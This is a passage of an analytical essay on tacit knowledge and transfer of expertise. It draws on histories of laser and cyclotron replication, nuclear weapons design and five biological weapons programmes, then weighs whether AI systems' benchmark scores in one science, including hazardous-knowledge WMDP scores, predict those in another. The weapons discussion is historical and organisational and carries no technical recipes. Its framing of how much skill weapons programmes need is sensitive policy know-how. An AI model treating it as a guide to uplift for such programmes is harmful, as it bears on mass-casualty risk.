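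The best-known test of the idea is *The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins. He interviewed scientists at British laboratories who were trying to copy a new kind of laser developed by a Canadian laboratory. They were experienced researchers, and descriptions of the laser had been published, but nobody got one to work from written sources alone. The scientists who succeeded had all been in personal contact with a group that already had a working laser. Talking to someone who knew about the laser but had not built one did not help, and even long contact with a successful group did not always lead to success.

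Collins followed only a few laboratories and did not control who talked to whom, so the groups with good contacts may also have been more determined. Contact with a working group evidently saves a great deal of time, but it can't be the only way to acquire the skill, because whoever built the first laser of this kind had no such group to learn from.

Dennis tells a similar story about the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor, Ernest Lawrence, and his group at Berkeley published many papers on it, but physicists elsewhere often could not build one without help from one of his students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental nuclear physicists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his cyclotron would work. Even specialists in what looks from outside like the same field can therefore lack each other's tacit knowledge.

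### What nuclear designers know

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the same is true of nuclear weapons. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, without asking for classified information (as described in the reprint in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). Designers at the two main American laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict what a design would do, but they insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement.

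Few people have that judgement. Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, put the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. Dennis gives about 50 at the height of the Cold War, and says that the laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative designer. It takes that long even though the recruit already knows much of the relevant physics and learns from experienced designers in a laboratory organised to teach. Delbrück took about as long to get from his first interest in biology to his best-known experiment.

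MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that people could, in a sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The facts in physics textbooks will survive as long as libraries do, but tacit knowledge disappears when the people who have it die without teaching anyone. They reasoned that if countries stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons for about two generations, nobody would be left who had done it. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to go through something like the original invention, even with all the documents.

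The first designers of the atomic bomb were some of the best physicists in the world, but they badly underestimated the job, mostly because they overlooked problems outside physics. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join because the work would be too easy. Less than three years after the plan, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from work that planners had first meant to do elsewhere, but much of it came from engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

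The other evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, passed on a detailed description of it in 1945. Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even with the help of scientists who had worked on the original. According to news reports that Dennis treats with caution, Pakistan received a complete bomb design from China in 1982, and the design seems to have speeded up the Pakistani programme very little.

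These comparisons depend on more than the designers' skill. The Soviet Union had to create a whole nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, and this alone might have taken four years. A better test would give a competent group all the documents, plenty of money and a working industry. The United States came close to this in 1952, when it founded Livermore as a second weapons laboratory. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests failed. Dennis blames their lack of experience, but adds that they were trying to make weapons quite unlike existing ones, so the failures do not show that they could not have copied an old design.

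Skills can also fade within a working programme. The historian Alex Spelling gives an example in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of a book on biological weapons. In the early 2000s the American government tried to resume making one component of a missile warhead, but specialists had retired since the Cold War, and the work ran into problems and rising costs. The government eventually succeeded, so the lost skill only delayed the work.

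MacKenzie and Spinardi accept several limits to their claim. Anyone starting again would know that the weapons can be made and roughly how hard it is, which the first designers did not. Some of the necessary tacit knowledge also exists in civilian nuclear power and in other military work. Their research also does not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude weapon fairly quickly. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, still counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

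### Three newcomers and a paper design

An experiment at Livermore in the 1960s seems to point the other way. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, its managers wanted to find out whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from public sources. They called it the Nth Country Experiment, after worries about how many more countries would get the bomb.

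The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published what the government has released about the experiment. The laboratory began the experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently received their doctorates, David Pipkorn and David Dobson. Robert Selden, also a recent graduate, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could use published literature and unclassified computing help, but had to avoid contact with secret information. They communicated with their supervising committee in writing, so that no specialist could give anything away through a facial expression.

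The managers expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort, and a "hypothetical test" followed in April 1967. They then spent months explaining the project to government agencies without knowing whether the design would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who had edited their report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of the Hiroshima bomb.

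Nobody outside the government can check that verdict, because officials removed the report's main conclusions before releasing it. But Frank and his colleagues were well qualified to judge and had no obvious reason to flatter two beginners. The outsiders in Schraagen's soft-drink study did worse, but they had only minutes and no books, while the Livermore physicists had years and a large technical literature, including much published since 1945. In Bransford and Schwartz's terms, the Livermore experiment tested how well the physicists could learn a new subject as well as what they already knew.

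When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not. The laboratory chose its recruits strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of Americans with doctorates in physics. They worked in one of the world's leading physics laboratories, though cut off from most of its staff. One team's result also cannot show how often such teams would succeed.

A design on paper leaves out most of the work of making a weapon. Nobody in the experiment had to make a part, find that it was faulty and work out why. An appendix to the report assumed that the imaginary country had laboratories, factories and trained workers. The main plant alone would have employed several hundred people and cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Access to the nuclear material is still the main barrier, according to the National Security Archive. The physicists also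 chose their type of design partly because it was more challenging, and two reviewers remarked that a government might care more about quick results.

The experiment only partly contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi. Designers with ten years of training were improving advanced weapons, whereas Dobson and Selden were working out an early kind that others had already built. Much of the tacit knowledge at Los Alamos also lay in engineering and manufacture, which the experiment did not test. But it does weaken the claim that design depends on learning from experienced designers, because capable newcomers seem to have managed without them when they had enough time and knew that the problem had a solution.

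### Five biological weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), an article she expanded into a book in 2014, that past programmes contradict the assumption that anyone with the right information can make biological weapons cheaply and easily. Many people have assumed this because biological weapons depend less on large industrial plants. Her research took more than a decade and included two years in Kazakhstan studying the former Soviet programme, as well as interviews with former weapons scientists from the Soviet Union and the United States.

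In her account, results depended more on specialised skill, teamwork and stable working conditions than on information. Spelling reports her view that scientists trained in one branch of biology, such as virology, cannot easily transfer their expertise to another, such as biochemistry. The skills are also spread across a team. She gives the example of a civilian influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was published as an eight-page article. The scientists, technicians and support staff had learned far more than the article could record.

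Teams lose such skills easily. According to Eden and colleagues, both the American and the Soviet programmes suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one place or group to another. This is why she emphasises organisation. A manager who breaks up a team, or frightens its members into silence, destroys some of what they know.

| Programme | People and organisation | Outcome |
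|---|---|---|
| United States | Scientists shared ideas freely, but the programme had low priority and repeated reorganisations | Working weapons that did not meet the armed forces' needs |
| Soviet Union | Vast resources, with secrecy, political interference and falsified results | Working weapons of established kinds, but not the new kinds it sought in its last 20 years |
| Iraq | A fairly strong scientific base at first, then staff chosen for loyalty to the ruling party | No working weapon |
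| South Africa | Little outside control, and a director who, in her account, diverted resources for personal gain | No weapon capable of mass casualties |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | Ample resources and a stable base, but staff chosen for loyalty | No working biological weapon |

Secrecy made it harder for weapons programmes to achieve skill, teamwork and stability. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but continued its programme in secret. *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons*, a 2015 book review from the Arms Control Association, describes how many Soviet facilities kept their scientists from sharing skills with one another or with other institutions. Some scientists invented results to avoid punishment for slow progress. American scientists, who worked before the ban, could talk to colleagues in universities, companies and allied countries.

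Secret programmes lose much of what helps scientists work in an unfamiliar field. When managers isolate groups of staff from each other and hire for loyalty, they prevent meetings like the one that solved the purification problem in Dunbar's study, and they leave fewer people who could notice a mistake.

Some of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's best evidence comes from differences within the Soviet programme. One former director described shielding his facility from political interference and encouraging his scientists to solve problems together and talk to foreign colleagues. She credits much of the Soviet progress to a few directors and politicians like him. Compartmentalisation then stopped these facilities' knowledge from spreading to others. All the facilities belonged to the same state programme, so differences between countries cannot explain why some did better. But the directors were describing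 their own work and may have exaggerated their part in its success.

### Trained scientists in the wrong specialty

Aum Shinrikyo was a religious cult that recruited science graduates in Japan in the 1980s and 1990s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes it as more like a state than most terrorist groups, because it had money, organisation and a settled base. The leader of its biological work had been a graduate student in virology, but most of the work lay in other branches of microbiology, where he was closer to a task expert than a domain expert.

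The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make biological weapons and failed each time. When it moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for secrecy, it lost some of the skill it had built up. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, speculated that American statements about how easy such weapons were to make had been meant to mislead groups like his. Like Oppenheimer's colleagues, he had misjudged the difficulty of a task that nobody around him had done.

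The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its senior chemist had a master's degree in organic chemistry, and the cult made a chemical weapon that it used in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The same leader ran the chemical and biological efforts under the same secrecy, so the contrast fits the idea that a match between training and task matters. But this is only one pair of cases, and the two kinds of weapon pose different problems. Fear of the leader, haste and choosing staff for loyalty may explain the biological failure just as well as the wrong specialty does.

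### Where the argument is open to challenge

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book for the roundtable, complained that it never clearly defined success. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that a footnote defined it as producing a working weapon able to cause mass casualties. By that definition the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, and the other three failed. But Hymans noted that the South African programme had done its main job of supplying weapons for assassinations. He also pointed to a deadly accident at a Soviet plant in 1979, years before the programme completed the weapon involved. A programme can therefore be dangerous well before it meets her definition.

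Hymans had a more serious objection. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote that Iraq, South Africa and Aum had copied the Soviet style of management, which she considered the opposite of what a programme needs. If so, management can't explain why the Soviet Union succeeded and the others did not. Hymans suggested that the Soviet programme was so large and fragmented that scientists could escape some of the interference. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that Soviet scientists had little freedom, that South Africa's had plenty and still failed, and that results depend on all the factors together. This may well be true, but with at least eight factors and only five programmes, some combination will fit almost any set of results. The two successful programmes were also by far the largest, so money and staff numbers may account for much of the difference.

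Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, wondered how the Soviet programme had produced anything at all with so many problems. He thought it was a poor test of what a better-run programme could do with newer biological techniques. A badly run programme can show that bad management wastes skill, but not how much skill a well-run programme would need.

Dennis accepts that people can rebuild tacit knowledge by trial and error, and concludes that its absence is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without it is likely to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The Soviet and British bomb programmes support this view, since both succeeded within years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley does not claim the barrier is permanent either. She rejected the suggestion that governments could safely leave such programmes to fail, because time and continuity are what people need to acquire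 the skill. She thinks inspections help even when they find nothing, because a group that has to keep moving or hiding learns more slowly.

Scientists from civilian fields can also retrain. Everyone at Los Alamos was new to nuclear weapons in 1943, because nobody had ever made one. But Dennis mentions that many American physicists of that generation had built radios as a hobby, which taught them to solder, read circuit diagrams and find faults. This is the kind of transfer through shared parts that Thorndike described. India and Israel also seem to have applied knowledge from their civilian nuclear programmes to weapons. Iraq began its biological programme with a fairly strong scientific base, but lost it when the regime replaced professional scientists with party loyalists. So civilian expertise can be enough to start from if the programme keeps its experts and gives them years to adapt,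 though the wartime physicists also had thousands of colleagues and the full support of a rich government.

Commercial tools can reduce the skill that a task requires. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Companies later built machines that replaced much of this skill, and users today need training on the machine but not years of practice. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument would still hold with newer gene-editing tools, and people now ask the same about help from AI systems.

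Iraq's nuclear programme is evidence that equipment does not replace skill. Iraq was unusually successful at buying equipment, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that its staff still needed time to learn to use it, and had not solved their main problems when the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. Companies have most reason to simplify tasks that many customers perform, so tools will probably reduce the skill needed for common laboratory work first and leave rarer skills scarce for longer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that a team also has to make the separate steps work together, which a machine for one step does not do.

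The programmes historians know about may also not be typical. According to the Arms Control Association, the outside world knew very little about the Soviet programme between 1972 and 1989, when one of its scientists defected to Britain. If a programme of that size could stay largely hidden for 17 years, a small state might have succeeded without anyone finding out. This is less likely for terrorists, who usually want people to notice what they have done. The terrorist groups missing from the record probably gave up early or never tried, perhaps because they preferred simpler weapons, as the reviewer Philip Egert suggested.

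Even a complete list of small programmes would probably be short, so it would prove little. If three programmes each had an even chance of success, all three would still fail one time in eight. If each had a 30 percent chance, all three would fail about one time in three.

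## Whether an AI system's score in one science predicts its score in another

Researchers can test fairly easily whether AI systems that do well in chemistry also do well in biology, because they can give the same questions to dozens of systems, whereas historians have only a handful of weapons programmes to compare. Systems that do well in one science generally do well in the other, but much of this correlation comes from comparing strong systems with weak ones. The correlation is weaker among the leading systems, which worry governments most.

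Whether an AI system's score in one science predicts its score in another is a separate question from how training in one affects performance in the other, as with the six students' exam scores in chemistry and economics.

### What a score consists of

Researchers often describe test scores with a *factor model*, which psychologists developed to study human ability. It splits the score of system *i* in subject *s* into four parts:

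$$\text{score}_{is} = d_s + w_s\,g_i + u_{is} + e_{is}$$

The number *d<sub>s</sub>* is lower for subjects with harder tests. The system's general level, *g<sub>i</sub>*, is the same in every subject, and the weight *w<sub>s</sub>* is how many points one extra unit of *g<sub>i</sub>* adds in this subject. The special part, *u<sub>is</sub>*, is what the system can do in this subject beyond what its general level predicts, perhaps because its developer bought many chemistry problems for training. Finally, *e<sub>is</sub>* is noise, such as lucky guesses.

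Suppose a system has a general level of 5. On a chemistry test with a *d* of 50 and a weight of 4, its general level predicts a score of 50 + 4 × 5 = 70. If its special part for chemistry is −3 because its developer neglected the subject, and luck adds 1, it scores 68. On a biology test with a *d* of 60 and a weight of 2, the prediction is also 70, and a special part of 2 raises the score to 72. If special parts are usually this small compared with the differences in general level between systems, a system's chemistry score predicts its biology score well.

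Nobody can observe the general level directly. Researchers usually estimate it with *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between systems. The share it captures depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share is

$$\frac{1+(K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first principal component explains 4.2/5, or 84 percent, of the variance in their standardized scores. It would explain 20 percent even if the tests were uncorrelated, so a share of 40 percent is less impressive than it sounds.

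### How closely scores rise together

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly AI systems ranked on every pair of about 15 benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Because the rankings are so similar, the institute combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch AI Capabilities Index.

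Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23 percent of the possible scores existed. Among models that had taken the same tests, two dimensions captured over 90 percent of the variation. They then hid some known scores and had a program estimate them from the rest, with a median error of 4.6 points. For 27 models released after the program's data ended, five scores per model were enough to predict the others with a median error of 4.8 points.

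In other analyses, a single dimension captures between about half and nine tenths of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five popular benchmarks, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten. The lowest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a much more varied set of tests, including video and computer use.

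| Analysis | Systems | Benchmarks | Share captured by one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |

These studies build on earlier work with older systems. Ilić and Gignac found one general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, but later papers disagree about how much of the variation it explains. Krakauer puts it at about 66 percent, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos at 85 percent. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models. In 2024 Ruan and colleagues used a few dimensions from standard benchmarks to predict performance on other tasks. The *ADELE technical blog* (2026) attributes the disagreement over the number of factors mainly to the changing population of AI systems.

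One way around this problem is to describe the tasks instead of comparing the systems. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. They estimated a system's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in the natural sciences, and adding other systems to the study would not change that number. The method also predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the alternatives they tried. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the method has since appeared in *Nature*.

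In a test of 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while reasoning improved in models that work through problems at length before answering. A system can therefore improve at reasoning without gaining as much knowledge of any particular science. Two systems at the same general level may differ in the same way that Schunn and Anderson's outside psychologists differed from the memory researchers.

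### Chemistry, biology and hazardous knowledge

Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on whether an AI system's chemistry score predicts its biology score. Epoch AI's named categories are mathematics, coding and reasoning, and Zhou and colleagues put all the natural sciences on one scale. If scores in mathematics and coding rise together, scores in two natural sciences probably do too, but few studies report the correlation between sciences.

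The most direct comparison uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could have both peaceful and harmful uses. The biology set has 1,273 questions and the chemistry set has 408. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives scores for four models, with margins of error in brackets.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
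| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% (±1.8) | 76.5% (±4.2) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% (±1.9) | 73.3% (±4.3) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% (±2.0) | 65.9% (±4.6) |
| Code World Model | 78.1% (±2.3) | 64.6% (±4.5) |

The four models rank in the same order in biology and chemistry, which would happen by chance one time in 24, and the correlation between their scores is about 0.87. But the top two models are almost tied in biology, and the margins of error for the bottom two overlap heavily in chemistry, so a slightly different set of questions could easily change the order.

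A larger study covers 26 chat models, all now old. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, estimated each model's general level from 12 ordinary benchmarks, on which one dimension captured 71 percent of the variation. That general level had a correlation of 0.88 with WMDP scores in biology and 0.81 in chemistry, compared with 0.78 for GPQA. (The paper prints the WMDP figures with a minus sign because it counts knowing less about weapons as a better score.) The amount of computing used to train a model predicted WMDP scores about as well, with correlations of 0.91 for biology and 0.83 for chemistry.

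A developer who improves a model's general ability should expect it to answer more questions on hazardous science correctly, as it would with other difficult science questions, unless the developer takes steps to prevent this. But WMDP tests only knowledge, which is the part of weapons work that is easiest to write down.

Individual systems can still have large special parts. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores how well models judge research taste in scientific papers. Five of the models scored between 47 and 71 in physics, the best subject for most models. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro scored 59 in finance, 50 in medicine and only 16 in physics. The paper suggests this reflects the mix of material in its training, and attributes another model's physics score of 6 to an unstable run of its tools. In the factor model, Doubao's low score would be a special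 part and the other model's would be noise, but the scores alone cannot distinguish the two.

Special parts also appear within a single science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials. Among 14 of them, the order on polymer questions agreed fairly well with the order on all questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. Yet the model in twelfth place overall came seventh on polymers. (The true agreement is slightly lower, since the polymer questions count towards the total.)

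A low score in a hazardous subject can mean that a system does not know the answers or that its developer stops it from giving them. Safety filters blocked two of the Claude models in that study from answering some questions on viral biology, and the scoring counted each blocked question as wrong. For systems like these, general scores are likely to be poor predictors of scores in hazardous subjects.

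### Why a near-perfect correlation may not rank the best systems

A correlation depends on how much the systems in the sample differ. Suppose that both weights are 1, there is no noise, and the special parts in chemistry and biology are independent with a variance of 1. The two scores share only the general level. If its variance is *V*, each score has a variance of *V* + 1, and the correlation between them is

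$$\frac{V}{V+1}$$

Across all systems from the past several years, from very weak to very strong, *V* might be 25, which gives a correlation of 25/26, or 0.96. Today's leading systems are much more alike, so *V* might be 1 among them, and the correlation falls to 0.5 even though the special parts are the same size.

| | All systems | Leading systems |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the general level | 25 | 1 |
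| Correlation between chemistry and biology | 0.96 | 0.5 |
| Pairs of systems in the same order in both subjects | 91% | 67% |
| Typical error in predicting biology from chemistry | 1.4 points | 1.2 points |

The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. Random guessing would order 50 percent of pairs correctly, so among the leading systems a chemistry score is only a modest guide to which one is better at biology. Despite the 0.96, the best system in chemistry is often not the best in biology.

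The prediction error, however, hardly changes. A chemistry score still predicts a leading system's biology score to within a point or so. That is accurate enough for an official to judge whether any system has passed a certain level, but not to decide which of three similar systems needs the strictest safeguards.

Real samples often include models of very different ability. The models in Ren and colleagues' study ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the strongest open models of early 2024. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem, since one of its benchmarks covers systems from 2019 to 2025, and systems that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

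Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that their estimates put 92 percent of pairs of models in the right order, but they allowed a margin of five points. Leading systems are often within five points of each other, so the figure is weak evidence about comparisons between them, which are the ones people care about most.

Krakauer's results look like an example of a narrowing range of scores. He split the models by release date and calculated the average correlation between four benchmarks within each period. It was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven from the following six months, and 0.43 for four released after that. He interprets the decline as a sign that models are becoming more specialised. They may be, but the newer models' scores were also bunched near the top of old tests, which would lower the correlations even if nothing else had changed. Four models are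 also too few to settle the question.

### Other reasons a prediction can fail

A test is saturated when the best systems score about as high as anyone can. Krakauer fitted curves to the best scores over time and estimated that they level off at about 94 percent on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 92 percent on a hard subset of GPQA. Scores reach 100 percent on few tests, partly because some answer keys contain errors. Once every system scores about 90 percent, the remaining differences are mostly noise and predict little about scores in another science.

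The WMDP chemistry questions may have reached this stage. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the three best models scored 78.2, 77.5 and 77 percent. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, scored 76.5 percent in the other report. The two teams may have run the test differently, but all four scores differ by less than the test's margin of error, even though the newer models are presumably much better at chemistry. If a developer's new model scores no higher than its old one on such a test, that is little evidence that the new model knows no more about hazardous chemistry.

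Test questions may also have appeared in a system's training data, which researchers call *contamination*. Suppose a system has memorised the answers to 40 of a test's 100 questions and can solve half of any others. It scores 40 + 30 = 70, but on a fresh test of the same difficulty it would score 50. As with Carla's chemistry score, the higher figure makes the prediction too optimistic. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites studies in which rewording questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically. Partly to detect contamination, Zhou and colleagues include a scale for how unlikely a question is to have appeared on the web or in textbooks.

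Contamination can make tests look more or less closely related than they are. If newer systems were trained on more old tests than earlier ones, their scores on all of those tests will rise together, even where their abilities have not improved.

Small samples make scores noisier, as they do when examiners give doctors too few cases. If luck accounted for half the variation on each of two tests, the scores would correlate at only 0.5 even if the underlying abilities matched perfectly. Running the same test twice can change a score by one to three points, according to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, and different testing software can change it by more than five. Correlations are also less certain when they are based on few systems, and Epoch AI accepts pairs of benchmarks with as few as five in common. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.73 from five systems has a 95 percent confidence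 interval from about −0.4 to 0.98.

The most serious problem is that nearly all these benchmarks test question answering, while a scientist also has to choose problems, design experiments and make them work. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built four kinds of test from 4,760 scientific advances in eight disciplines. A system had to pick the method behind an advance from four options, propose a method of its own, say whether a claimed advance would happen by a certain date, or predict when it would happen. The table shows results for advances made after each system's training data ended.

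| Model | Picks the method (chance 25%) | Proposes a method (out of 10) | Says whether it will happen (chance 50%) | Predicts the date (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 5.0 | 49% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 4.0 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 3.3 | 52% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 3.5 | 45% | 0.50 |

Scores for picking a method and for proposing one rise together, roughly as the factor model predicts. But a system's score for picking methods doesn't indicate whether it can tell which advances will happen, since no system did much better than chance at that. Llama 3.3, the worst at picking methods, was the best at predicting dates. Forecasting is only a small part of research, and scientists might also do badly at it. Even so, a system's multiple-choice score would have been a poor guide to some kinds of scientific judgement.

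Predicting the results of experiments seems to be hard in every science. In one version of the test in *SciPredict* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro was right 28 percent of the time in chemistry, 27 percent in biology and 26 percent in physics. These scores are about equal, as we would expect from a strong general factor, but far below leading systems' scores on GPQA. Skill can therefore be similar across subjects and still differ greatly between kinds of task.

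### General ability in people and in AI systems

In people, a general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in mental test scores, according to Krakauer. The figures for AI systems are often higher, but this does not mean their abilities are more general than ours. Psychologists usually find the human factor among people of similar age and schooling, whereas a sample of AI systems from several years is more like a group of children aged 3 to 15. In such a group, children with bigger feet know more words because both grow with age, but among nine-year-olds alone, shoe size predicts very little.

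Release date and size partly explain why AI systems' scores on different tests are correlated, as age does for children. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variation on each of his five benchmarks. When he removed its effect, the share of variation captured by a single dimension fell from 90 to 77 percent. Kearns found that the average correlation between 19 reasoning tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he controlled for model size, measured by the number of parameters. So much of the general factor remains among systems of the same date or size, though these may still differ in how much their developers spent on training.

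Even a strong general factor need not come from one underlying ability. Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a system better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want systems that do everything and developers fund work on all the abilities. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

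The institute found a hint that a model's skills depend on what its developer works on, rather than on one general ability. The hint came from the second-largest dimension of its data. Models that scored high on this dimension were good at computer tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had concentrated on computer tasks. If the skills were one ability, this focus should have made Claude unusually good at mathematics too. The dimension was only borderline significant, and the institute accepts that this is weak evidence.

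The difference matters for anyone who uses general scores to predict skill in a hazardous subject. In a deep world, the prediction would hold even if the developer had never trained the system on that subject. In a contingent world, it would hold only while developers keep training their systems on everything, and it could be badly wrong for a subject they had neglected or deliberately left out. Epoch AI suggests testing this by finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what was in a system's training data, so it is hard for them to know which tasks are unusual for it.

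## Which human limits on transfer apply to AI systems

Researchers can test the causes of human specialisation more directly on language models than on people. They can train a model only on mathematics and then test it on chemistry, or give it the same problem fifteen times with no memory of earlier attempts. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that some human limits are much weaker in AI systems, while others are almost the same.

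### Limited years of study

A chemist who moves into biology has to learn a second literature in limited time. Pretraining covers both literatures at once, and every copy of the model starts with that knowledge. Jones's burden of knowledge, which pushes scientists into ever narrower specialties, therefore constrains a model much less.

*Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* illustrates the breadth of general-purpose models. GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination and got between 95.6 and 97.2 percent right. Some of the questions date from 2019 and may have been in the training data, and three of the models did worse on questions with images. But few people could match those scores and also write programs or answer graduate physics questions.

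Even a very broad model lacks some knowledge, and reasoning for longer does not supply it. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) measured how much reasoning improved the answers of 15 models in 13 subjects. Reasoning helped in mathematics, physics and chemistry, but in subjects that depend mostly on facts it could not make up for missing knowledge and sometimes made answers worse. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) found that in medicine, a model's knowledge predicted its accuracy better than its reasoning did on four of five tests. A model is therefore likely to resemble a human outsider in subjects on which people have published little.

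### Familiar problems with one change

Chess masters lose most of their advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by slightly altering a familiar kind of problem. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a standard multiple-choice medical test and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice.

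All six models did worse on the altered questions, although the medicine had not changed. The two that work through problems at length before answering lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 93 to 84 percent and o3-mini from 96 to 79 percent. The other four lost between 26 and 38 points. Llama 3.3 fell the most, from 81 to 43 percent.

The drop does not prove that the models were only matching patterns. A question is harder when the right treatment isn't listed, because the person answering has to rule out every option instead of choosing the right one at once. Bedi and colleagues did not give the altered questions to doctors, who might also have done worse. Doctors rely on familiar patterns too, like the residents who misread a tracing because they remembered an earlier banker. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and most newer ones reason at length, so their scores would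 probably drop less.

For *IsoSci* (2026), Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban took problems from existing science tests and had a language model match each one with a problem in another science that needs the same steps but different facts. They kept 144 pairs. One problem might ask for the pressure of a gas and the other for the acidity of a solution, and in both the solver recalls a formula, puts in the numbers and calculates. They compared five models that reason at length, each with either a similar model that does not or the same model with reasoning switched off.

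Reasoning corrected a wrong answer in 69 cases, counting each pair once per comparison, and in 63 of these it corrected only one twin. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts, since better use of the twins' shared structure should have helped with both.

Their figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Reasoning corrected 75 answers out of at most 1,440, or about 5 percent. If it had helped with a random 5 percent of problems, it would have corrected both twins in only two or three pairs, but it did so in six. The numbers are small, but there is some sign that part of the gain did come from the shared structure.

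### Noticing an analogy

Most students who read about the general and the fortress could use the story to solve the tumour problem, but few thought of it without a hint. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) ran a similar test on people and GPT-4, using business problems that earlier stories could help solve.

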